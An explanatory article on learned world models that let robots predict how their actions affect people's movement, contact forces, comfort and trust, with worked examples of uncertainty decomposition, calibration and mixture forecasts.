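# Learned world models for robots that estimate uncertainty about the effects of actions on people

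## What is a world model of people, and what does it mean to know how sure it is?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and the action that a robot or other agent takes. A robot can use it to compare actions before carrying any of them out. A robot that works near people, such as a delivery robot in an office or an assistive robot in a home, needs a model that covers people as well as objects. The effects of its actions on a person include changes in how the person moves, what force they feel, how comfortable they are, what they believe about the robot and how they behave the next time they meet it. People react in many ways, and a model's training data includes only some of these reactions, so one best guess is rarely enough. A useful prediction gives a range of outcomes with a degree of confidence, and developers have to check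 that confidence against what people do.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms hold mental "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. The team also reports that the field has no consensus on what the term means today, and that researchers apply it to video generators, simulators and planners. In the team's view, a useful world model predicts how the environment changes when the agent intervenes, and which uncertainties remain. This is roughly the sense that matters for a robot among people.

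### World models, policies and forecasts that ignore the action

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, puts the definition in symbols. Write $h_t$ for the history up to time $t$, meaning everything the robot has observed and done, and $a_t$ for the action it is considering now. An action-conditioned world model is a probability distribution

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

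over the next observation $o_{t+1}$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. (Other authors predict the next state instead, the state being whatever about the scene determines what follows, including things that no sensor picks up.) To look further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the next input and repeats the step, which produces a rollout.

A policy, unlike a world model, is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, where $g$ is the task. A policy that imitates careful human operators might behave well around people, but it contains no explicit forecast of what would have followed from a different action, so a planner cannot use it to compare options.

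A model can also predict the future without taking the current action as an input, in the form $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)$. Such models are attractive because they can learn from ordinary video, which has no record of actions, but Zhu points out that they "implicitly average" over whatever behaviour the data contain. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents all of these distributions together and describes robot systems that learn several of them jointly. A system's name is therefore a poor guide to the important distinction, which is whether the robot's proposed action is an input to the forecast.

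Suppose a robot meets a pedestrian head-on in a narrow corridor. It can continue straight or veer to one side, and it needs to predict whether the person will step aside. In past encounters, the robot did each equally often, and people stepped aside 70% of the time when it continued straight and 10% of the time when it veered. A forecast that ignores the robot's action gives 40%, which is wrong for both actions. If the designers then reprogram the robot to always continue straight, the forecast stays at 40% while the true rate rises to 70%. The 70% figure assumes that the recorded rates reflect the effect of the robot's actions, which recorded data alone may not establish.

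The numbers are invented, but pedestrians' behavior does depend on a robot's speed. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* found that pedestrians in crowded public spaces leave more room for robots than for other people, and that the gap grows roughly in proportion to the robot's speed. A model that left speed out would predict too little clearance around fast robots and too much around slow ones.

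### Why people are harder to predict than objects

Unlike a box, which may have an unknown weight but makes no decisions, the pedestrian in the corridor has an intention that the robot's sensors do not record directly. In Zhu's formula for the ideal prediction, the distribution over the next observation is an average over all the hidden states that fit the history, each weighted by its probability. If the history fits both someone about to go left and someone about to go right, even a perfect model has to give weight to both. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that deterministic models may blur such futures together. This would be dangerous in the corridor, because a model that minimises squared error on one predicted position would place the pedestrian midway between left and right, directly in front of the robot, where hardly anybody goes.

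People differ in which side they take to avoid a robot. In *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025), sixteen students in Japan walked towards a goal while a wheeled robot approached at half a metre per second from one of five directions, including straight ahead. Of the fifteen students in the final analysis, nine tended to go left and six right, with no significant preference overall. Their waists turned towards the chosen side before they moved sideways, so posture indicated their choice earlier than position did. The instructions told participants to go left or right, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would refuse to give way.

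Pedestrians also predict what the robot will do. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) write that earlier work on robots among pedestrians largely treated people as moving obstacles. They ran two studies of 45 people each, in which participants walked up and down a hallway placing stickers while a robot travelled the other way. People moved more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled which side it meant to pass on than when it signalled its final destination, particularly if the robot kept updating that side during the encounter. A model of the pedestrian therefore has to include, in some form, what the pedestrian expects the robot to do.

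In Goyal and colleagues' formula for that inner model, the pedestrian gives each possible robot intention a probability that falls exponentially with the cost of the observed motion under that intention. A parameter $\lambda$, which represents inattention, makes these probabilities more equal. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the pedestrian treats every intention as equally likely and learns nothing from the robot's motion. Real distraction seems less extreme. In the second study, motion that revealed the robot's intention still helped distracted people to move smoothly, though their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this benefit.

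People also remember how a robot has behaved, and this changes how they act around it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that crosses paths with the same office workers every morning. If the robot is predictably cautious, people learn that they can push past it. The paper represents this with two hidden variables: a short-term strategy, which is how heavily the person currently weighs progress against safety, and a slower-changing belief about whether the robot is assertive or defensive. The belief affects behaviour only through the strategy, so the robot gets indirect evidence about it at best. The paper's tests concern cars merging into a lane, but the same problem applies to the delivery robot. A model that fits the office workers well in the first week may be wrong by the tenth, partly because of how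 the robot itself has behaved.

### Two reasons to be unsure

Suppose the corridor robot plans to stay on its current path, and its designers trust two models equally. One gives a probability of 0.9 that the person will step aside, and the other gives 0.5. If the robot kept only the average, 0.7, it would lose information it needs about how much the models disagree.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in outcomes or noise in observations, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which more relevant data would reduce. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single model's probability can express only aleatoric uncertainty. Training has kept one hypothesis about the odds and discarded all the others. Expressing epistemic uncertainty requires a distribution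 over the possible values of the probability itself. The smallest example is the probabilities from two models, each given equal weight.

The law of total variance then separates the two kinds. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person steps aside and 0 if not, and let $\Theta$ be the probability from a model picked at random among the trusted ones. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\Theta(1-\Theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\Theta).$$

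The total on the left is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, not far below the maximum of 0.25 for any yes-or-no outcome. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the average of the two models' variances. These are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the average is 0.17. The second term, the epistemic part, measures the disagreement between the models. Each model's prediction lies 0.2 from the mean, so this term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

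Because the mean fixes the total, very different situations can produce the same 0.7:

| Probabilities from equally trusted models | Mean | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 from seven models, 0 from three | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the top row, the models all predict that people vary, and more data of the same kind would not reduce that uncertainty. In the bottom row, each model predicts one outcome with certainty, but the predictions conflict, so some must be wrong, and further encounters would show which. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same contrast for an ensemble (a group of separately trained networks), in which each network estimates the aleatoric uncertainty and the diversity among networks describes the epistemic uncertainty.

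For outcomes on a scale, such as how far the person moves, the law has the more general form

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, \omega]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big[\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \omega]\big],$$

where $x$ is the model's input, here the history and the action, and $\omega$ ranges over the plausible models. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with using it to split predictive uncertainty in this way.

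The arithmetic is exact, but the labels are less reliable. Models trained on data with the same gaps can agree and all be wrong, in which case the epistemic term is zero even though the models lack the relevant data. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the robot senses. Sale and colleagues count omitted variables as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. On that view, uncertainty about which way a pedestrian will turn is aleatoric for a robot that tracks only positions, and some of it disappears once a camera detects the twist of the waist. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a different boundary. They call it epistemic uncertainty when a robot cannot see whether a toy car is under a table, although the robot would need to move and look, and more training would not help. They also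 criticize research on robots and people for using such terms inconsistently, and their own example shows how easily that happens. Defining the two kinds by whether more training data would reduce them at least helps a developer decide when to collect more.

### Calibration and coverage

None of this shows that the 0.7 is right. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, and the word can also mean the procedure that produces this agreement. Höltgen (2026) gives a simple version in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, in which about 90 of 100 events forecast at 0.9 should occur, regardless of which ones. Suppose the robot in the corridor relies on forecasts that people will move out of its path, and those made with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. The forecasts imply that 10 people in 100 will stay in its path, but 40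 will. No single encounter could reveal this error, because a 90% forecast allows for some people staying put. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together.

Calibration matters for decisions because it makes expected payoffs reliable. Höltgen shows that if forecasts are calibrated within each group of cases with the same stakes, the expected total payoff equals the actual total, so the policy with the higher expected total delivers more. He also bounds how misleading a test can be. If a set of forecasts has an average error of 0.2, at most about 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 from that set would show an average error under 0.05. Testing a robot on a few hundred people is therefore somewhat reassuring, provided the people it meets later resemble those in the test.

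When a robot predicts an outcome such as a position, it often needs a region rather than a probability. A prediction set is a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as a patch of floor where a pedestrian is likely to be in two seconds. Coverage is how often the set contains the true outcome. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds on average over all cases, from conditional coverage, which holds for each kind of case. If nine pedestrians in ten are adults walking steadily and the tenth is a running child, prediction sets that always contain the adults' positions and never the child's have 90% marginal coverage but no coverage for running children. Conformal prediction, which sizes prediction sets using errors on held-out data, guarantees marginal coverage if new cases resemble that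 data.

A model can also achieve high coverage without predicting anything useful. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that the set of all possible outcomes has full coverage and maximal size. For example, a robot that predicts a pedestrian could be anywhere in the corridor will always be right, but it will never move because it treats no part of the corridor as free.

Probabilities have the same weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes a weather forecaster who predicts a 0.3 chance of rain every day of the year. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster is calibrated but "still not very informative". The corridor forecast of 40% for every person and every action is likewise perfectly calibrated over the recorded encounters, but useless for deciding whether to veer. It lacks sharpness, the degree to which forecasts distinguish one case from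 another.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, so lower is better. It can distinguish a calibrated model that accounts for the robot's action from one that doesn't. The constant forecast of 0.4 is calibrated and scores $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ on average. A model that gives 0.7 when the robot holds its line and 0.1 when it veers is also calibrated, but it scores 0.21 on one half of the encounters and 0.09 on the other, an average of 0.15.

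*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) uses the term "social world model" for the component that predicts how another person would respond to each candidate move, and proposes testing it against two baselines. The first predicts from the history without the move, and the second uses each move's average response rate, regardless of the person. A model has to beat both, because otherwise its apparent skill might come only from learning that some moves work better on average. For a robot in a corridor, that means distinguishing a pedestrian who has already begun to turn from one who is looking at a phone.

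A world model of people must therefore represent the varied ways people react, give a separate forecast for each action open to the robot, and assign probabilities that match how often the predicted reactions occur. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. The constant 40% forecast matches how often the reaction occurs overall, but it is the same whether the robot holds its line or veers. A model that gives sharply different forecasts for the two actions may still be overconfident, so that reactions it predicts with 90% probability happen only 60% of the time.

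## Which effects on people can robots predict?

Designers first have to choose which effects a model should predict. A camera can record where a pedestrian walks. When a robot helps someone dress, the force of the sleeve on their elbow is harder to measure, because the robot's sensor is at its own wrist, on the other side of the cloth. Measuring comfort or trust usually requires asking the person. When an effect is harder to measure, there is less training data, and designers have to assume more about what the measurements mean.

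### Movement

A robot can get training labels for its predictions of people's movement by waiting a moment and observing where they go. In *NavThinker*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a navigation system that predicts this movement separately for each action the robot could take. The robot has a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. A pretrained vision network converts each patch of a depth image into a set of numerical features. The world model takes the features of recent frames and one of the four actions, and predicts the features of the next frame. Smaller networks called decoders convert features into a depth image and into the future positions of nearby people.

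The policy, a network that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, then receives the predicted features for all four actions along with the current camera view. It must learn how to use them, because no explicit formula picks the best of the four forecasts. During training, it also loses reward when the predicted paths of people come too close to the robot.

In simulated buildings, a policy without the predicted features or the penalty for predicted closeness reached its goal in 43% of episodes and had a human-collision rate of 47%. Adding the predicted features raised success to 56% and lowered the collision rate to 39%. Adding the penalty raised success to 59% but left the collision rate at 39%, so almost all of the safety gain came from giving the policy the forecasts. In a different set of buildings, without further training, NavThinker succeeded less often than Falcon, an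 earlier system that also makes forecasts (47% against 52%), but had a lower human-collision rate (38% against 41%). These high collision rates suggest that the benchmark is difficult and that none of these systems is close to ready for real corridors.

NavThinker effectively predicts a single outcome for each action. Hu and colleagues write the next features as a sample from a probability distribution, but they train the model to minimise the squared distance between predicted and actual features, which favours one average forecast. The decoder then produces one path per person. These paths had an average error of 1.74, presumably in metres, which is about the width of a corridor. The pedestrians were simulated characters that walk towards goals and avoid collisions, so the model learned how a robot's actions affect those characters rather than real people. Hu and colleagues also ran the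 system on a four-legged robot among real people, but they give no figures for that trial.

Querying a world model at every step also takes time. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by using world models only during training, to score candidate actions. The policy chooses among 100 motions, each lasting 0.8 seconds, obtained by clustering recordings of people walking. Each training step compares ten candidates, five that the policy currently favours and five chosen at random. One world model predicts each nearby person's position and speed after each candidate. Another predicts the layout of the ground ahead, such as pavement, road or parked vehicles. A formula then combines progress towards the goal, smoothness, the risk to people before and after the move, and whether the motion stays on walkable ground into a score. Training shifts the policy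 towards candidates that score above the average of the ten.

Once training ends, Hong and colleagues discard both world models. The remaining policy takes 65 milliseconds per decision, while a planner that runs the world models live takes 1.2 seconds. Agents using the policy reached their destinations without a collision 77.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the live planner and 37.3% without any scoring by world models. Hong and colleagues also paired a planner with standard pedestrian forecasters, which gave success rates between 52% and 54%. Assuming that each person keeps walking at a constant velocity gave a slightly higher rate, 56%. They conclude that more accurate forecasting alone does not make navigation safer.

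The saving in time has a drawback that these scores don't measure. After deployment, the robot doesn't forecast what the people around it will do, so it has no prediction whose uncertainty it could estimate. Its policy does assign probabilities to the 100 motions, but these describe how strongly the policy favors each motion, not how likely a pedestrian is to act in a certain way.

Even during training, the forecasts of people were single values, with an average position error of 0.18 metres. The network for the ground layout starts from random noise and could generate varied futures, but Hong and colleagues deliberately left pedestrians out of its target images. Both networks make one prediction per candidate with no rollout, so they miss delayed reactions, such as a person giving way two seconds later.

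Hong and colleagues trained the model on recordings of real pedestrians, which they rebuilt in a game engine. This is an advantage over using programmed characters, but the model took another pedestrian's motion as input, rather than a robot's. People in crowded places leave more room for robots than for each other, so the model may be somewhat wrong about how they react to a robot. Hong and colleagues have not yet tested the policy on a robot.

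### Contact force

A robot pulling a hospital gown onto someone's arm can hurt them if the sleeve catches on an elbow, even if the robot never touches them. *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Erickson, Clever and colleagues, 2017) showed early on that a robot could predict the forces a garment applies to a person and act on the predictions. At each moment, the model takes in thirteen numbers from the robot's gripper (position, velocity, rotation, and the forces and torques from the gown) and no camera images.

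The prediction has two stages. A network called the predictor, $G$, takes the measurements so far and a proposed action, and outputs the measurements the gripper would record over the next fraction of a second. A network called the estimator, $F$, converts those measurements into forces at 37 points on the fist, forearm and upper arm. Writing $x_{1:t}$ for the measurements up to now and $a$ for the proposed action, the predicted forces after $H$ time steps are

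$$\hat f_{t+H} = F\big(x_{1:t},\, G(x_{1:t}, a)\big).$$

To train the estimator, Erickson and colleagues needed the force at each point on the arm, which is very hard to measure on a real person but easy to calculate in a simulator. They first tuned properties of the simulated cloth, such as stretch and friction, to match measurements from real dressing. They then generated 10,800 simulated dressing trials in which the robot moved at random, including trials in which the gown caught on the arm.

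The robot then used model predictive control, which means planning by predicting the results of candidate actions, carrying out the start of the best one, and planning again. Five times a second it compared 28 candidate movements and chose the one with the lowest cost:

$$J(a) = 0.5\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{37}\hat f_i\Big)^2 - 20\,(\text{forward motion}) + 0.5\,(\text{rotation}).$$

Without a reward for forward motion, staying still would sometimes carry the lowest penalty. Squaring the total force makes each extra newton add more to the penalty than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 newtons adds 1.5, while going from 9 to 10 adds 9.5. Low forces therefore hardly slow the robot, but as a sleeve tightens, the penalty soon outweighs the reward for moving forward.

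Ten able-bodied participants aged 18 to 30 held one arm still, bent at a right angle, while a robot dressed it. In half of the trials the robot had to pull the sleeve past the elbow. In the other half it started at a height where moving straight ahead would catch the gown on the participant's fist. A trial failed if the force at the gripper exceeded 10 newtons. Erickson and colleagues varied how far ahead the model predicted, with 80 trials for each percentage below:

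| Prediction horizon | Sleeve past the elbow | Catch on the fist avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.05 s | 97.5% | 26.25% |
| 0.2 s | 98.75% | 97.5% |

With a prediction horizon of 0.01 seconds, the robot predicted nearly identical forces for all 28 movements, so it kept pulling without turning until it reached the force limit. A horizon of 0.05 seconds was long enough for the elbow but usually too short for the fist, where the robot had to lower its gripper before the cloth tightened. The robot's movement around the elbow came from the predictions and the cost function, without an explicit rule for it.

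The experiment is good evidence that the predictions were useful for choosing actions, but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because Erickson and colleagues measured forces at the gripper in the real trials, not on the participants' skin. The model also outputs one force value for each of the 37 points, with no estimate of uncertainty. If the sleeve might either slide free or catch, the model predicts a single intermediate force, so the robot can't distinguish a reliable 4 newtons from an even chance of 0 or 8.

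Later work replaced the simulated forces with measured ones. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that simulators still model the forces between cloth and bodies too inaccurately. They trained a vision-based policy, which proposes movements, in simulation, and a separate force model on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. The force model takes a three-dimensional image of the arm and garment, the last five force readings and a proposed action, and predicts the force at the next time step. The robot discards actions with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons. Of the rest, it carries out the one to which the vision policy assigns the highest probability.

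In 240 trials with ten new people, the robot covered 81% of the person's arm on average, compared with 71% for two methods without the force model. The average excess over the 5.4-newton limit was 0.09 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the other methods. Sun and colleagues' model learned from real examples, but it predicts only the total force at the robot's wrist as a proxy for what the person feels, whereas Erickson and colleagues' estimator, trained only on simulated examples, predicts force at 37 places on the arm.

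It too outputs a single value. Its average error was 0.006 newtons for the people in the training data and 0.048 for new people, nearly eight times as large, though still under 1% of the limit. Even so, some forces exceeded the limit. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to prediction errors and partly to the roughly 4% of time steps when none of the sampled actions had a low enough predicted force. They suggest a safety margin below the limit as one remedy, but a single predicted value can't be used to decide how wide to make it. The margin has to cover rare events, such as a snagged sleeve, which have little effect on the average error.

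All of these participants held their arms still, which *Dressing in Motion* (2026) describes as a common assumption that limits comfort and natural interaction. Newer systems have begun to allow arm movement. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) reports 264 trials with 12 participants who moved their arms, sometimes uncooperatively. The force on a moving arm is harder to predict because it depends on what the person does next as well as on the robot.

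Force models have gone further for contact with objects. *MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts a robot arm's camera images and forces over the next 50 control steps, about 1.7 seconds. It also estimates the probability that something will go wrong, such as a part jamming. The median warning came almost a second before the problem. On familiar tasks, the warnings had a balanced accuracy of 0.765, where guessing would give 0.5. That score measures whether warnings come at the right moments, so a model with badly calibrated probabilities could still score well.

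The data behind *MAIA* would be hard to reproduce with people. Of its 2,852 recordings, 1,817 contain an anomaly, and human operators demonstrated many of these anomalies on purpose. Researchers could not repeatedly jam a sleeve against a patient's elbow to collect data. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) notes more generally that data collection for feeding and dressing is risky and difficult to scale. Force models for people therefore have the fewest examples of the events that are most important to predict.

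### Comfort

The same force can be acceptable on the forearm and unwelcome on the stomach, and people differ in how much they accept in each place. In navigation, developers often use distance as a proxy for comfort. Hong and colleagues' formula, for instance, adds a penalty of $\exp(-d^2/(2 \times 1.25^2))$ for a pedestrian at distance $d$, and halves it for members of the agent's own group. The penalty is 0.73 for any stranger one metre away and 0.14 for any stranger 2.5 metres away.

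Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, instead try to learn where a particular person accepts contact and how much. Their target variable is a comfort threshold for each part of the body, the largest force the person is happy to feel there. To get starting values, they showed 98 adults, about half of whom reported a disability, a drawing of a soft, human-like robot and asked which of 37 body regions it could touch. The starting threshold for body part $b$ is

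$$f^{\max}(b) = 0.7 \times f^{\text{pain}}(b) \times S_r(b),$$

where $f^{\text{pain}}(b)$ is the force at which that part begins to hurt, taken from biomechanical research, and $S_r(b)$ is how often respondents chose the part, divided by the figure for the most popular part. If a part with a pain limit of 100 newtons (an invented figure) received half as many votes as the most popular one, its threshold would be 35 newtons. It isn't obvious that halving the votes should halve the force. The survey asked where people would accept touch, and the formula converts the answers into how hard.

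The robot then corrects the thresholds using what the person tells it. For example, it treats "My stomach hurts a bit" as a request to lower the threshold for the abdomen slightly. In a separate study by Madan and colleagues, ten of eleven participants preferred describing their discomfort this way to specifying a change in newtons.

The robot's whole arm may touch several parts of the body at once, and reducing pressure on the shoulder can increase it on the chest, so thresholds alone are not enough to choose its movements. PrioriTouch therefore also learns an order of priority among body parts and the task. After a complaint, the robot moves away, tries different orders in a simulated copy of the scene, and resumes with the best one. The pause averaged 52 seconds and shortened to about 30 as the estimates improved.

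The learning rule represents epistemic uncertainty as a bonus added to the expected reward for each place in the order. The bonus is larger in situations unlike those already tried, so uncertainty makes the robot more willing to try an option. This is why Madan and colleagues confine the trials to simulation. The comfort thresholds are still single values, with no indication of how many complaints, if any, they are based on.

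Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system in a simulated bed bath, in which a real robot wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Seven preferred it to a simpler method that reorders priorities whenever a force exceeds its threshold. Its average ratings were only slightly higher, at 4.82 against 4.65 for comfort and 4.65 against 4.59 for safety on a five-point scale. Both methods scored near the top of the scale, so it would be hard to detect much of a difference with only eight people. The study also did not test predictions of comfort, which would require forecasting a person's rating before the contact and checking it afterwards.

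### Trust

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) ran that kind of test for trust. They asked 32 participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a robot could perform a given task successfully. Each participant rated three tasks, watched the robot attempt two others, and rated the three again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the robot either succeed at both or fail at both. One version of the experiment used a real household robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and another used a self-driving car in virtual reality.

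Trust carried over more to tasks of the same type as the one demonstrated. In the household experiment, ratings for tasks of the same type ended up 0.28 points from the rating for the demonstrated task, while ratings for tasks of a different type ended up 1.78 points away. After a success, trust also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, the gap from the demonstrated task's rating was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. Earlier models used a single overall level of trust, which can't represent either pattern.

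Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function that gives a value to every task. One version uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The function represents how capable the person believes the robot to be at each task, and each success or failure updates it by Bayes' rule. Similarity comes from the wording of the task descriptions, so a success with a bottle of soda raises predicted trust for a can of chips more than for following a person. With a prior mean of zero, predicted trust in task $x$ is

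$$\tau(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + k(x,x)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mu(x)$ is the believed capability, $\sigma^2$ is noise, and $k(x,x)$ is the remaining uncertainty about that capability. If $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, predicted trust is 0.84 when $k = 0$ but 0.69 when $k = 3$.

$k$ represents the person's uncertainty about the robot, not the model's confidence in its own forecast. The model does not represent the robot's uncertainty about the person, and it outputs a single trust value with no range around it.

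Soh and colleagues compared this version with a neural network and with a hybrid, in which a small network corrects the Bayesian update. They tested all three on participants and tasks left out of training. These are the average errors for the household experiment, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model of trust | New participants | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.273 |
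| One trust level for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.195 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian process with learned initial experience | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.156 |

An error of 0.16 is roughly one point on the seven-point scale. The hybrid's advantage over a single trust level is clearer for new tasks than for new participants, where it is modest given standard errors of about 0.01. Soh and colleagues also report a log-likelihood score, which is usually used to test probability forecasts. Here it treats the rating itself as a probability, so even a perfect prediction of a 0.8 rating would score 0.50, although the ideal score is 0. The hybrid scored 0.558 on new participants, compared with 0.578 for a single trust level and 0.662 for constant trust. None of these figures measures how often a participant's rating would fall inside a stated range.

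In one of their own examples, after the robot succeeded at avoiding obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". The descriptions use similar words, and the model has no output that could show that the moon task is unlike anything in its training data.

### What the chosen variable leaves out

A robot that optimises one of these variables can do badly on everything the variable omits. Force, for example, omits contact area. Five newtons spread over ten square centimetres is a pressure of 5 kilopascals, while the same force on one square centimetre, under the edge of a tight cuff, is 50 kilopascals. Madan and colleagues list pressure, shear, speed, duration and manner of approach among the reasons real contact can feel different from what people said they would accept. Posture, clothing and fatigue can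 also change how contact feels, so a threshold learned in the morning may be wrong by evening.

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) proposes scoring care robots on whether the contact was physically acceptable as well as on whether they finished the task. It cites the international standard ISO 15066, which sets different force limits for different parts of the body. These limits would improve on a single limit at the robot's wrist, but some dangers involve no contact, and so no force on the person, until something goes wrong. *Embodiment Meets Environment* gives the example of a robot holding a knife near a person.

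Reported trust has a different problem, because more of it isn't always better. Soh and colleagues note that too much trust leads people to rely on a robot when they shouldn't, so a robot that chose its actions to maximise the rating could make people less safe. Their participants also only watched the robot, and its tasks were not critical, so a rating given after seeing it drop a lemon may not predict whether someone would let it lift them out of bed.

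*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of physical contact between people and humanoid robots, calls for models that include comfort, effort and physical limits. It also calls for giving the controller estimates of people's intentions with calibrated uncertainty. Both are necessary because calibration can't make up for a missing variable. A robot helping someone dress could predict the force of a sleeve on their arm with perfectly calibrated uncertainty, keep it below 5 newtons every time, and still frighten them by reaching for the arm too fast.

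## How can a model represent the many ways people may react?

Almost every model in the previous section predicts one outcome for each action. As the corridor example showed, training such a model to minimise squared error can put its forecast midway between left and right, where hardly anybody goes. Suppose a person will step one metre to the left or one metre to the right of the robot's path, each with probability 0.5. Predicting no sidestep is always wrong by one metre, so the average squared error is 1. Predicting "left" is exactly right half the time and wrong by two metres the other half, so the average is 2. *A semantic belief-state world model for 3D human motion prediction* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes the same problem in body movement, where models that predict poses directly average over several plausible movements and collapse to a mean pose.

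Adding a margin of error around the single guess doesn't fix this. Suppose people's final positions vary by about 20 centimetres around each side. The best-fitting single bell curve peaks in the middle and has a standard deviation of 1.02 metres. It gives a 23% chance that the person ends up within 30 centimetres of the middle, but the true chance is about 0.02%. The model's forecast needs to allow more than one peak.

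### Mixtures of possible paths

A mixture model predicts several candidate paths, gives each a probability, and surrounds each with a region of uncertainty. An influential example comes from driving. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, predicted how other vehicles would move given one vehicle's planned path. Write $s^A$ for the plan, $s^B$ for the other vehicle's future path, and $x$ for everything observed so far. The forecast is

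$$p(s^B \mid x, s^A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x, s^A) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(s^B_t \mid \mu_{k,t}(x, s^A),\, \Sigma_{k,t}(x, s^A)\big).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of candidate $k$, $\mu_{k,t}$ is its predicted position at time $t$, and $\Sigma_{k,t}$ sets the size and shape of the uncertainty around that position. All three depend on the plan, so a different plan can change both how likely the other driver is to yield and where they would go. Two candidates with probability 0.5 each would be enough to represent the person who steps left or right.

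Each recording shows only one of the possible reactions. For each recording, training finds the candidate $k^*$ whose path is closest to what happened and minimises

$$-\log \pi_{k^*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}\big(s^B_t \mid \mu_{k^*,t},\, \Sigma_{k^*,t}\big).$$

The first term raises that candidate's probability and lowers the others'. The second term adjusts the candidate's width and moves its path towards the recorded one. Recordings of people who went right therefore don't shift the "left" candidate towards the middle.

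Tolstaya and colleagues trained a network with 287 candidates on 19 million driving scenes. In 95% of training examples, the network received the path that one vehicle went on to take, as a stand-in for its plan. In the rest it received no plan, so the same network can forecast with or without one. The difference between these two forecasts is a measure of how much a plan matters:

$$D(s^A) = \int p(s^B \mid s^A) \log \frac{p(s^B \mid s^A)}{p(s^B)}\, ds^B.$$

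The interactivity score is the average of $D$ over the plans vehicle $A$ might follow. In the corridor example, people step aside 70% of the time if the robot continues straight and 10% if it veers, and a forecast made without knowing the robot's action gives 40%. For continuing straight, $D = 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 \ln(0.3/0.6)$, which is 0.18. For veering, $D$ is 0.23, so the score is about 0.2. The score would be zero for a pedestrian who ignores the robot. Tolstaya and colleagues used the score to choose which vehicles mattered most for predicting their own car's path. This worked better than choosing the nearest vehicles when they kept up to four vehicles, and worse when they kept more. Because the score compares two of the model's own forecasts, it can be high even when the predicted reaction is wrong.

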